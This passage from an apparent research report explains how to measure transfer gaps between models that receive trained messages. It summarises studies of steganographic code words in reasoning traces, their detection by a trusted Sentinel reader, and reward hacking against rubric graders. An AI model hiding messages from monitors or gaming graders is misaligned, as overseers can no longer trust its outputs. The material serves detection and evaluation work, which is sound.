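The teacher trained on the student type without a preference did better than the untrained teacher with the Qwen student but worse with the other two. The teacher trained on four types kept a clear advantage with all three. Part of that advantage could come from learning to satisfy the gates, which worked the same way for every student model. But accuracy also rose for students without a preference, from 15.2% to 25.1% with Gemma and from 43.1% to 62.1% with Llama. The comparison leaves out the subgoal teacher,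 so it can't show how much of the transfer was due to variety.

Xu and colleagues built the gates because real model families were too alike to serve as different types of student. When they removed the gates that enforce preferences and tried six fixed teaching strategies, the Qwen, Gemma and Llama students gained different amounts but responded best to similar strategies. Instructing a model to have a preference didn't work well either. The instructed students were supposed to reply only with a complaint when the teaching didn't suit them, but they did so 28.9% of the time and usually went on solving the problem.

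This seems to conflict with Yang and Fan's finding that the uplifts from particular web-development skills were nearly uncorrelated between models. But models may respond similarly to broad teaching strategies and still differ in which detailed instructions help them. A developer who wants a teacher to adapt to different students may therefore gain more from varying the students' needs, as the gates do, than from adding another model family to the training receivers. The final test still needs a different family, because every student type in training ran on the same Qwen model.

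## Computing the transfer gap

The transfer gap compares a sender's uplift on training receivers with its uplift on held-out receivers. An evaluator should calculate it for the untrained sender as well as the trained one, because the same message can help some receivers much more than others even if the sender wasn't trained on any of them.

### Three versions of the gap

The *raw gap* is the difference between the two uplifts in points:

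raw gap = uplift on training receivers − uplift on held-out receivers

If there are several held-out receivers, the evaluator first averages their uplifts, separately for receivers from the training receiver's family and for those from other families.

The *normalized gap* is the share of the uplift that failed to carry over:

normalized gap = 1 − (uplift on held-out receivers / uplift on training receivers)

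The transfer gap ratio is 0 if all the uplift carried over to the held-out receivers and 1 if none did. A value above 1 means the messages harmed the held-out receivers, and a negative value means the messages helped them more than they helped the training receivers. The ratio is unreliable when the uplift on the training receivers is close to zero and meaningless when that uplift is negative.

The *corrected gap* subtracts the gap that existed before training:

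corrected gap = raw gap of the trained sender − raw gap of the untrained sender

There is a shorter way to calculate it. A receiver's *training gain* is its score with the trained sender's message minus its score with the untrained sender's message. The score without a message cancels out, so

corrected gap = training gain on training receivers − training gain on held-out receivers

The evaluator still needs the scores without a message, because a large training gain may only undo harm that the untrained sender's messages did.

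### A worked example

Suppose developers train a sender on receiver A, then test it on B, which belongs to the same family as A, and on C and D, which come from two other families.

| Receiver | No message | Untrained sender | Trained sender | Uplift before training | Uplift after training | Training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (training receiver) | 40 | 55 | 80 | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| B (same family) | 38 | 53 | 72 | 15 | 34 | 19 |
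| C (other family) | 45 | 58 | 66 | 13 | 21 | 8 |
| D (other family) | 35 | 50 | 57 | 15 | 22 | 7 |

The gap between A and the other families is:

raw gap of the trained sender = 40 − (21 + 22) / 2 = 18.5

raw gap of the untrained sender = 15 − (13 + 15) / 2 = 1

corrected gap = 18.5 − 1 = 17.5

Training added 25 points on A and an average of 7.5 on C and D, so 30% of the training gain carried over.

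The normalized gap looks more favorable. It is 1 − 21.5/40 = 0.46, so more than half of the uplift carried over. But 14 of the 21.5 points on C and D were there before training. Calculated from the training gains alone, the normalized gap is 1 − 7.5/25 = 0.70.

For B, the raw gap is 6 points and the untrained sender's gap is zero, so the corrected same-family gap is also 6 points. This means 76% of the training gain carried over. Most of the loss therefore appears only when the receiver comes from another family.

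The evaluator should report both the gap in points and the share of the gain that carried over, because the two measures can rank senders differently. In the *SHERPA* experiments, the teacher trained on four student types gained 20.4 points over the untrained teacher with the Qwen student and an average of 11.7 with the Gemma and Llama students. The corrected gap is 8.7 points, and 57% of the gain carried over. The teacher trained only on students without a preference gained 3.4 points with the Qwen student and lost an average of 2.8 with the other two. Its corrected gap is smaller, at 6.2 points, but none of its gain carried over.

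### Why the correction is needed

Receivers differ in how much they can gain from any message. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that people had written without targeting a particular model. It ran 87 tasks with and without the skills on 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its files. The skills helped all 18, but the uplift ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1. If GLM 5.1 had been the training receiver and Gemini the held-out one, the raw gap would have been 21.6 points even though no training had taken place.

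The gain also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in the Claude Code harness and 11.1 in OpenHands. An evaluator should therefore treat the model and its harness together as the receiver, and use the same harness for all receivers where possible.

One reason for such differences is headroom, the distance between a receiver's score without a message and the maximum. Another is the ability to carry out advice, which can let a stronger receiver gain more despite having less headroom. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on the same kind of tasks. GPT-5.5 scored higher than Qwen3.5-27B without skills in every harness, but it also gained 3.5 to 8.4 points more from them.

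On one exam-scheduling task, the skills favored integer programming, an exact method that can be slow, although the task also allowed simpler ones. In the Codex harness, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the task in all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three runs with them. GPT-5.5 solved it in all three runs with the skills, switching to a simpler method in one run after its solver was cut off. On 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. Each condition had only three runs, so chance probably explains some of these reversals.

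Receivers also differ in how closely they follow instructions. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale*, had a model grade how closely agents followed the instructions in about 500 skills. On a scale of 0 to 100, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88, while Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-Coder-Next and two other models scored about 57 to 60. Some of the lower scores may reflect a lack of ability rather than a tendency to ignore instructions, but in either case a receiver can't benefit from a good instruction that it doesn't carry out.

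The untrained sender's messages go to the same receivers as the trained sender's, so the gap they produce estimates how much of the trained sender's gap comes from differences between receivers in headroom, ability and obedience. The untrained sender should be the exact model that training started from, with the same prompt and length limit as the trained sender.

### Repeating the calculation on another scale

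A gain of 10 points is a small part of what a receiver at 20% could gain, but half of what a receiver at 80% could gain. To allow for this, *SkillsBench* also reports gains as a share of headroom, a measure that Richard Hake used in 1998 to compare physics courses:

gain as a share of headroom = gain in points / (100 − score without a message)

For the worked example, this gives:

| Receiver | Headroom in points | Uplift before training | Uplift after training | Training gain |
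|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| B | 62 | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| C | 55 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| D | 65 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The raw cross-family gap is now 0.31. Subtracting the untrained sender's gap of 0.02 leaves a corrected gap of 0.29. The share of the training gain that carried over is still 30%. For B, the corrected gap is 0.11 and the share is 74%. The conclusion stays the same because all four receivers started with similar scores.

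If a receiver is much stronger than A, the gain in points and the gain as a share of headroom might give different answers. Suppose receiver E scores 80 without a message, 86 with the untrained sender's message and 91 with the trained sender's. Its training gain of 5 points is 20% of A's, but as a share of headroom the gain is 5/20 = 0.25, which is 60% of A's. Both figures are valid, so the evaluator can't say with confidence how much of the gain carried over. Harder tasks, on which E's score without a message is closer to A's, would give a clearer answer.

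Real results show the same problem. In OpenHands, the *SkillsBench* skills raised GPT-5.5 from 51.5% to 67.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 27.5% to 44.7%. DeepSeek gained more points (17.2 against 15.8), but GPT-5.5 gained a larger share of its headroom (33% against 24%).

The grading rule can also create a gap. *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) graded agents on a list of requirements for each task. Skills raised the share of requirements met by a similar amount for every model, between 5.1 and 7.4 points. But under a stricter rule that counted only tasks where the agent met every requirement, the gain was 19.2 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.8 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

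For example, suppose a task has ten independent requirements. A receiver that improves from 90% to 96% on each one goes from meeting all ten 35% of the time to meeting them all 66% of the time. A receiver that improves from 75% to 81% on each goes from 6% to 12%. Both improved by 6 points per requirement, but under the strict rule the first gained about 32 points and the second about 7. When a grader checks several requirements, the evaluator should calculate the gap under both rules.

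### What the correction assumes

Economists call this kind of calculation difference-in-differences. They use it, for example, to compare the change in a region that adopted a policy with the change in a region that did not. It assumes "parallel trends", meaning that both regions would have changed by the same amount without the policy. In a transfer test, the corresponding assumption is that a real improvement in the messages would raise every receiver's score equally.

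That assumption may hold on one scale and fail on another, according to the review *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022). *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) shows that the conditions for it to hold on every scale are quite restrictive unless treatment is randomly assigned. Developers usually choose a training receiver for its price or availability, so they can't rely on that exception.

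Receivers might instead respond in proportion, so that a receiver that gets 60% as much as A from the untrained sender's messages also gets 60% as much from better ones. In the worked example, C and D got 14 points from the untrained sender and A got 15. If this ratio held after training, C and D would have gained 25 × 14/15 = 23.3 points from training. They actually gained 7.5, so the shortfall is 15.8 points, slightly less than the corrected gap of 17.5. If the two results had differed widely, the evaluator would have had to report both.

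If the budget allows a second training run, a receiver can serve as its own comparison. Developers train one sender on A and another on C, then measure C's training gain from each. C's headroom, ability and obedience are the same in both cases, so they can't explain a larger gain from the sender trained on C. Rotating the held-out families provides these comparisons without extra training runs, though the senders also differ somewhat by chance.

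### Counting receivers as well as tasks

The error of the corrected gap depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. It has to include only the uncertainty from the choice of tasks if the claim is about A, C and D alone, but also the uncertainty from the choice of receivers if the claim extends to untested families.

Standard methods often account only for uncertainty from the choice of tasks. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), for example, treats the questions as a random sample and the models as fixed, which is appropriate for ranking those particular models. *DEPART* (2026), a study of seven models in 54 languages, instead treats each model's responses to benchmarks and languages as random draws. Claims about new receivers need to account for this kind of variation between models.

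The paired formula for the standard error of uplift also gives the error due to tasks. For each task, the difference is now A's training gain minus the average training gain of C and D.

Suppose there are 200 tasks, and each receiver's training gain has a standard error of 3 points. If these errors are independent, the standard error of the corrected gap is √(3² + 3²/2) = 3.7 points. The 95% interval around 17.5 is about 10 to 25 points.

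Now suppose that the true training gains of different outside families vary with a standard deviation of 8 points. Two receivers add 8²/2 = 32 to the variance:

standard error due to tasks and receivers = √(13.5 + 32) = 6.7 points

The interval widens to about 4 to 31. Here is how more tasks or more receivers would change the errors:

| Design | Standard error, tasks only | Standard error, tasks and receivers |
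|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, 2 outside receivers | 3.7 | 6.7 |
| 2,000 tasks, 2 outside receivers | 1.2 | 5.8 |
| 200 tasks, 6 outside receivers | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Using ten times as many tasks reduces the full error less than adding four receivers does. The table assumes the receivers are independent. If they are correlated, the evaluator should divide the variance between receivers by the effective number of receivers instead of the actual number.

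The standard deviation of 8 points is an assumption, because two receivers are too few to estimate it well. C and D gained 8 and 7 points, but these results are close partly by luck, since noise from the tasks alone would typically make them differ by several points. Earlier tests with more families would give a better estimate.

With more receivers, the evaluator can use a method that Owen (2007) describes in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*:

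1. Arrange the results in a grid with a row for each held-out receiver and a column for each task. Each cell holds the scores for all three conditions: no message, the untrained sender's message and the trained sender's.
2. Draw rows at random, allowing repeats, until there are as many as in the original grid. Draw columns separately in the same way.
3. Calculate the corrected gap from the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet. Use the same drawn tasks for the training receiver.
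4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Drawing individual cells instead would understate the error, because it ignores what the cells in a row or column have in common. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) cites Peter McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind, but drawing rows and columns separately usually overstates the variance only slightly. Owen designed the method for large grids. With only C and D, a draw can contain C twice, D twice or one of each, which reveals little about other families. In that case, it is better to publish each receiver's result separately and limit the claim to those receivers.

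### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues developed a formal version of the transfer gap to detect steganography, the hiding of information in innocent-looking text. Older methods look for statistical differences between a suspicious text and ordinary text, but nobody has a collection of model reasoning known to contain nothing hidden. Anwar and colleagues therefore compare how much the text helps two readers. Reader R may have the code for the hidden information. Reader S, which they call the Sentinel, is a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't have it.

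steganographic gap = Iᵣ(M → Y | T) − Iₛ(M → Y | T)

normalized steganographic gap = 1 − Iₛ(M → Y | T) / Iᵣ(M → Y | T)

Iᵣ and Iₛ are the usable information in message M for readers R and S, given task T and correct answer Y. In a transfer test, R is the training receiver and S is the held-out receiver.

Anwar and colleagues estimate these quantities from the uplift of prompted models. If a message lowers a receiver's score, they count its usable information as zero, because an ideal receiver could ignore the message. Their normalized gap therefore can't exceed 1. A transfer test should keep negative uplifts, since real receivers often don't ignore bad advice.

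The method has three conditions of use:

- *The evaluator can capture the message and replay it.* Both readers must be able to get the same text separately.
- *The evaluator can observe the reader's response safely.* The test must not cause real harm or other irreversible effects.
- *The effect appears during the test.* If hidden content changes what a reader does only later, the gap can be zero.

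Saved explanations and reasoning traces usually meet the first condition, but an advisor that reads the receiver's first attempt, or a teacher that answers a student's questions, writes something different for each receiver. The evaluator can give C the messages written for A, which tests the text, or let the sender write new ones for C, which tests the sender. The two methods can give different gaps, because a sender that adapts well may help C even if its messages for A would not. The evaluator should state which method they used.

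### Dependence on the reader and the task

A positive gap shows that reader S failed to use something that reader R could use, but not that anyone hid it. Anwar and colleagues give an example in which the answer is either 0 or 1 and the message is the answer plus random noise. Reader R answers 1 whenever the message is above one half, and is right 69% of the time. Reader S always answers 1 and is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 points, although the message contains no code.

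Correcting for the untrained sender may not be enough in such a case. If training halved the noise, R would be right 84% of the time and S would still be right 50% of the time. The corrected gap would be 15 points, even though training had only made the message clearer. Testers should therefore first check that a held-out receiver can benefit from some honest message of the same kind. Anwar and colleagues also recommend using several comparison readers of different abilities, because a gap that persists with capable readers is better evidence of hidden content.

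An unfamiliar format can have a similar effect. In one of their experiments, a comparison reader judged loan applications from summaries that were longer and more analytical than those it had learned from. Its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 65.2% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style, which removed about a third of the measured gap. The measured gap is too large when the test underestimates the comparison reader's ability, and too small when it underestimates the other reader's.

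The gap also depends on the task. Anwar and colleagues disguised the words in reasoning traces but left the digits unchanged. When the task was to find the right answer to questions from mathematics, science and business, the gap was only 2.5 points, since the digits were enough to work it out. With the same disguise, the gap was 37.1 points when the task was to tell whether a trace mentioned being evaluated.

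A zero gap on one task can't rule out hidden content that matters for another. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite list of tasks, someone could construct a message with no gap on any of them but a positive gap on another task. They also prove that some messages are useful only to a receiver that has another piece of information. For example, the hidden content might be whether the answer matches a certain setting, which helps only a receiver that can see the setting. If receivers can see that setting in deployment but not in the test, the measured gap will be zero. Adding tasks still helps, because each one rules out more kinds of hidden content. The test should also give receivers everything they will have in deployment.

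### Readers that know part of a code

The coin-flip experiment, in which Anwar and colleagues trained models to use four code words, two or none, shows how the normalized gap changes with knowledge of a code. These are the results for different pairs of writer and reader:

| Code words known to the writer | Code words known to the reader | Normalized gap |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Four | About 0 |
| Four | Two | 0.29 |
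| Four | None | 0.92 |
| Two | Two | About 0 |
| Two | None | 0.70 |
| None | None | 0.01 |

The gap was near zero whenever the writer and the reader were the same model, as it should be.

In two of these pairings, the reader lacked exactly two of the writer's words, but the gaps were 0.29 and 0.70. An evaluator therefore can't predict the gap by counting unfamiliar words and has to measure it with a reader. Perhaps a reader that recognizes some of the words can work out more from the context. The same method gave no positive gap in a loan experiment whose code any capable model could read.

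### Weaker readers and negative gaps

A weaker reader can make the gap negative because it starts from a lower score. This happened when the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model read plain reasoning traces by the 14-billion-parameter one:

| Task and reader | Without the trace | With the trace | Uplift in points | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 14B | 32.3% | 91.2% | 58.8 | 0.87 |
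| School mathematics, 3B | 14.8% | 92.7% | 77.9 | 0.91 |
| Harder mixed questions, 14B | 43.7% | 70.6% | 26.9 | 0.48 |
| Harder mixed questions, 3B | 30.3% | 62.4% | 32.1 | 0.46 |

The raw gaps are −19.1 and −5.3 points. As shares of headroom, they are only −0.05 and +0.02, so the difference in starting scores explains nearly all of the negative gap.

A negative gap like this can hide a real loss. Anwar and colleagues next put about a quarter of the words in the school mathematics traces into a simple cipher for the comparison reader, while the 14B writer still read the plain version. The cipher raised the 3B reader's gap by 16.6 points, from −19.1 on the plain traces to −2.5. Because the gap was still negative, the −2.5 alone would suggest that the cipher did no harm. For a comparison reader of the writer's own size, the gap rose by 6.2 points, from −1.0 to 5.2. Subtracting the plain traces'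 gap serves the same purpose here as subtracting the untrained sender's gap in a transfer test, and it also shows that the cipher hurt the smaller reader more.

### Readers with more time to think

The same message can produce a smaller gap if the comparison reader reasons about it for longer. In most of these experiments, the readers had to answer immediately. In a separate test, Anwar and colleagues took the coin-flip traces with two code words and made two untrained Qwen models, with 3 and 14 billion parameters, reason about them up to a set length. Whenever a model was about to stop early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

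The normalized gap shrank as the allowed length increased. The models' reasoning also included the meanings of the code words more often, which suggests that they had decoded the traces and not just solved the puzzles themselves. But they had been instructed to decode any code words, so an ordinary receiver without that instruction might benefit less from the extra length.

Testers should therefore give training and held-out receivers the reasoning budget they will have in use, and report that budget with the gap. If the gap is large, a second run with a larger budget can help interpret it. If the gap then shrinks while the untrained sender's gap stays the same, the held-out receivers were able to use the content, but only with extra reasoning.

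## Telling gaming from honest tailoring

A transfer gap shows that a sender's messages help some receivers more than others, but not that the sender has gamed its reward. *AdviSD* describes an agent that reliably finds suitable flights but sometimes guesses the passenger's identification number when booking. An advisor trained with this agent should learn to recommend looking up the number and to say little about the search. Another agent that always looks up the number but searches badly would gain nothing from the same advice. This is honest tailoring, because the advice is true and relevant and the two agents differ only in whether they need it.

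Gaming also produces a gap, but the score rises without the help it is supposed to measure, for instance because the messages contain a private code. An evaluator who finds a gap therefore needs more evidence to tell whether gaming or honest tailoring caused it.

### How large honest gaps can be

None of the following studies suspected gaming, yet their gaps range from almost nothing to 39 points.

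Asawa and colleagues trained an advisor to help GPT-4o mini write reviews for five users, each of whom wants a particular length between 10 and 1,000 words. The advisor has to learn these preferences from the reward:

reward = 1 / (1 + |length − preferred length| / preferred length)

With the trained advisor, GPT-4o mini earned a reward of 0.94, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's reward rose from 0.433 to 0.836. If all of a model's reviews missed the target by the same proportion, these rewards would mean an error of about 6% for GPT-4o mini and 20% for Claude, compared with 130% for Claude without advice. Claude evidently got the essential information but followed it less exactly.

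On the Kalamang translations, the advisor trained with GPT-4o mini improved that model's score by 12.7 points and Claude 4.5 Haiku's by 4.9, from 40.2 to 45.1. Claude had less room to improve, but it also closed less of the gap to the human expert's score (43% against 69%). Asawa and colleagues conclude that an advisor most helps the model it was trained with because its advice is tailored to that model. In the tax example, however, the held-out GPT-5.2 gained more than the training receiver did.

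*AdviSD* swapped advisors between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a tool-use test. In both directions, its swapped advisors scored 3.1 points higher than swapped advisors trained only on the task reward. They still scored lower than the advisors trained for the model they were advising, which reached 67.8% with Gemini and 63.1% with Claude.

Skills show more variation. In *SKILLREVISE* (2026), a language model writes a skill, an agent tries the task with it, and the system rewrites the skill up to three times in response to failures. The study took the finished skills from 57 tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved this way and gave them to four other models. Each model also received skills revised in response to its own failures.

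| Receiver | No skill | GPT-5.5's skill | Skill revised for this receiver | GPT-5.5's skill as a share of the full uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28% | 58% | 72% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 47% | 67% | 54% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 11% | 19% | 46% | 25% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 28% | 33% | 58% | 18% |

Opus and Kimi both solved 16 tasks without a skill, so a difference in headroom can't explain why GPT-5.5's skills added 17 successes for Opus and only 3 for Kimi. *SKILLREVISE* attributes such differences to how well each model follows GPT-5.5's conventions for using tools and checking work.

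The scores with revised skills are probably too high. For each task, the study keeps the best of up to four versions and reports the run in which that version did best. Even if no version helped, a model with a 30% chance of success per attempt would pass at least one of four attempts 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). Few tasks are likely to be this uncertain, but some of the difference between the two skill columns must be luck.

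*CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote skills for 85 tasks and improved them using tests of the results written by a second session of the same model. The skills raised its own pass rate by 40.5 points, from 30.6% to 71.1%. Six other models gained between 35.4 and 44.1 points from the same skills. Two were also Claude models, but the four from other families gained 38.0 points on average, so the cross-family gap is 2.5 points.

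That gap looks larger when gains are measured as a share of headroom. All six models started lower than Opus and gained 40% to 54% of their headroom, while Opus gained 58%. GPT-5.2 scored 65.0% with Opus's skills and 69.8% with skills developed for it, which suggests a modest benefit from tailoring. Zhang and colleagues developed the skills on the same tasks they used for scoring, so some of the transfer may come from solutions to those tasks, which would help any model.

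The largest gap comes from Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026), in *WikiSkill*, who developed skills from agents' experience and tested them on new tasks. These are their results for editing spreadsheets, in percent:

| Receiver | No skill | Skills from Qwen3.5-4B | Skills from Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 14.6 | 21.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 40.8 | 40.6 | 81.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48.3 | 37.1 | 72.0 |
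| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50.5 | 18.1 | 63.4 |

The small Qwen model's skills raised its own score by 6.5 points and lowered Gemini's by 32.4. Tang and colleagues traced the harm to workarounds in the skills, such as writing Python commands on a single line, which helped the small model avoid errors but kept Gemini from writing complete scripts. The skills also prescribed many separate checks, and Gemini sometimes ran out of permitted steps before finishing.

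The same study contains gaps in the other direction. On mathematics problems, Gemma scored 56.7% with its own skills and 73.1% with those of the small Qwen model. A model can therefore be worse at finding useful procedures than at using them, and a sender's own receiver doesn't always benefit most. Because honest gaps vary this much, no threshold on gap size can separate tailoring from gaming.

### A gap that tracked gaming

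The clearest evidence of a gap caused by gaming comes from experiments in which the second model grades the output instead of using it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question has a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good answer. A grader model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the grader credits.

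Some runs used GPT-4o mini as the training grader, and others used gpt-oss-120b, which is more accurate but more expensive. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers every 25 training steps and looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly credited. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of these that the whole panel rejects:

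exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the training grader credits five equally weighted criteria that it didn't credit 25 steps earlier. If all three panel members reject two of the five, the exploitation rate is 40%. Looking only at new credits separates what the model has just learned from what it could already do. The measure is conservative because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

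| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| gpt-oss-120b | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the share of new credits that the panel rejects is more informative than its starting value of 39%. A grader that makes random mistakes also produces such credits, so the starting value is not in itself a sign of gaming. But random mistakes alone would not become more common as training continues. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine.

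Both training graders and one panel member, GPT-5.4, come from OpenAI. The exploitation rate is therefore probably too low, because any mistake GPT-5.4 shares with the training grader prevents a unanimous rejection.

HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed that the answers had become worse. The model trained with GPT-4o mini peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b kept improving and ended at 0.316. Each setting had only one training run, so the peak could come at a different step in another run.

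Mahmoud and colleagues also classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In 35%, the grader credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted content that was only related to the criterion. GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these errors as gpt-oss-120b, but in nearly the same proportions, so the better grader left fewer opportunities for gaming but of the same kinds.

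Quality fell even with the better grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model and the medical model trained with gpt-oss-120b. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness had improved by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

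The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, while under 9% rewarded correctness or avoiding something undesirable, so the model could score well by adding material. A new grader using the same rubrics would not have revealed this problem, just as a new receiver can't reveal that a set of tasks measures the wrong thing.

### What the shape of the curves adds

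In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar divergence and asked whether bias in the held-out grader could explain it. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model's answers to a separate benchmark. In the medical run of the 8-billion-parameter model, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%.

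If Claude were just a stricter grader by a constant amount, its whole curve would be lower, but it would not fall while the answers improved. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore the size of the gap and check whether the two curves move in opposite directions. They acknowledge that Claude's bias could also change as the answers change, for instance if it began giving lower scores to a new style. But the answers also became less varied and more like templates, which points to gaming.

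They then tried to make the reward harder to exploit. *Rubric dropout* removes a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion doesn't earn a reward every time. All answers to the same question are graded on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Share of criteria removed | Claude's score in medicine, steps 400–600 | Claude's score in science, steps 400–600 | Fall from the peak in science, in points |
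|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% | 21.5 |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% | 18.0 |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% | 16.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline but did not stop it. The reward on the full rubric hardly changed, so the models had not simply learned less. This supports the view that at least part of the decline came from exploiting fixed criteria. Dropout works less well when a rubric repeats a requirement in different words. If each of two such criteria has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, and it improved Claude's scores further.

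Dropout raised the peak scores only slightly, by 0.3 points in medicine and 2.3 in science at the 50% rate. Developers could get much of the same benefit by stopping training when Claude's score peaks. But they would then be using Claude's scores to choose the model, so they would need another grader for the final test.

### A grader's verdict and a receiver's answer

Results from graders don't apply directly to receivers, because a persuasive output with no substance can earn a reward from a grader but usually not from a receiver that has to solve a task.

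This protection depends on how the receiver's work is scored. The reward for review length comes from a word count, so no style of writing can make the score wrong. But Asawa and colleagues also trained an advisor to suit users' reading levels, using GPT-5 mini to judge whether each review was at the right level. An advisor trained this way could learn to make its receiver write reviews that GPT-5 mini wrongly judges to be at the right level.

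When two graders disagree about whether an answer contains a required fact, at least one of them is wrong, so a growing gap between a weak grader and a strong panel is fairly direct evidence of gaming. The same gap between receivers could be due to tailoring, because two receivers can gain different amounts from the same advice without either making an error, as with the two flight-booking agents.

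Evaluators can use four checks to tell the two apart:

| Check | Expected with tailoring | Expected with a private code | Another possible cause of the result in the third column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow held-out uplift during training | It usually rises or levels off | It stalls or falls while training uplift rises | Workarounds that hinder other receivers |
| Paraphrase the messages | Most of the uplift remains | Most of the uplift disappears | The paraphrase lost an exact command |
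| Explain ordinary conventions to the held-out receiver | Its uplift recovers | Its uplift stays low | It lacks the ability to follow the advice |
| Read the messages | The reason they help is clear | No reason is apparent, or the content is odd | The reader lacks expertise |

### Following uplift during training

The uplift from a message can be divided into the help that any receiver would get (g), the extra help that only the training receiver gets (s), and the harm to other receivers from content that doesn't suit them (c).

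uplift on the training receiver = g + s

uplift on a held-out receiver = g − c

transfer gap = s + c

A growing gap means s + c is growing. If held-out uplift also rises, the sender is still learning something of general use. If held-out uplift falls, either g is falling or c is rising. If it levels off, the held-out receiver may also have reached its highest possible score, but this can't explain a fall.

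This check gives the right result in both rubric studies. With GPT-4o mini as the grader, the training score rose while the held-out score leveled off or fell. The advisor and skill studies measured transfer only with finished senders, so they can't show when their gaps appeared. The spreadsheet skills from Qwen3.5-4B would probably look like gaming under this check, because c was so large for Gemini. A fall in held-out uplift is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't yet prove gaming.

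The evaluator can run the check without using up the held-out receivers by saving versions of the sender at regular intervals and testing them all after the developers have chosen the final one. The change between versions also needs an error estimate. If held-out uplift falls from 20 to 14 points and each figure has an independent standard error of 3, the standard error of the change is 4.2 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Pairing the results by task usually reduces this error.

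Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a second grader. They let the trained model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculated how probable it would find the same answers without the rubric:

self-internalization gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it

The result is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same things without the rubric as it would with it. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was 0.91 to 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of when that score did. The training grader's score kept rising almost to the end of every run, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked. Applying this method to a sender would require a written description of a good message, which uplift alone doesn't provide.

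### Paraphrasing the messages

A private code depends on particular words, symbols or formatting, while honest advice should still work when someone rewords it. The check has four steps:

1. Have a model unrelated to both the sender and the training receiver rewrite each message without changing its meaning. It should not see the task's answer or try to solve the task.
2. Keep commands, file names and numbers exactly as they are.
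3. Measure the training receiver's uplift with the original messages and with the rewritten ones.
4. Do the same with the untrained sender's messages, to find out how much damage rewriting does to ordinary text.

In the earlier worked example, the trained sender's uplift on receiver A was 40 points and the untrained sender's was 15, so training added 25. Suppose the uplifts with rewritten messages are 36 and 14. Training then still adds 22 points, or 88% of the original gain. If the trained sender's uplift fell to 20 instead, only 6 of the 25 points would remain, which would suggest that most of the gain came from something in the exact wording.

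The advice to look up a passenger's number should pass this check, and so should the small Qwen model's instruction to write commands on a single line. Both are tailored to one receiver, but they help because of what they mean. In Su's experiment with GPT-4o as a judge, by contrast, formatting alone earned credit.

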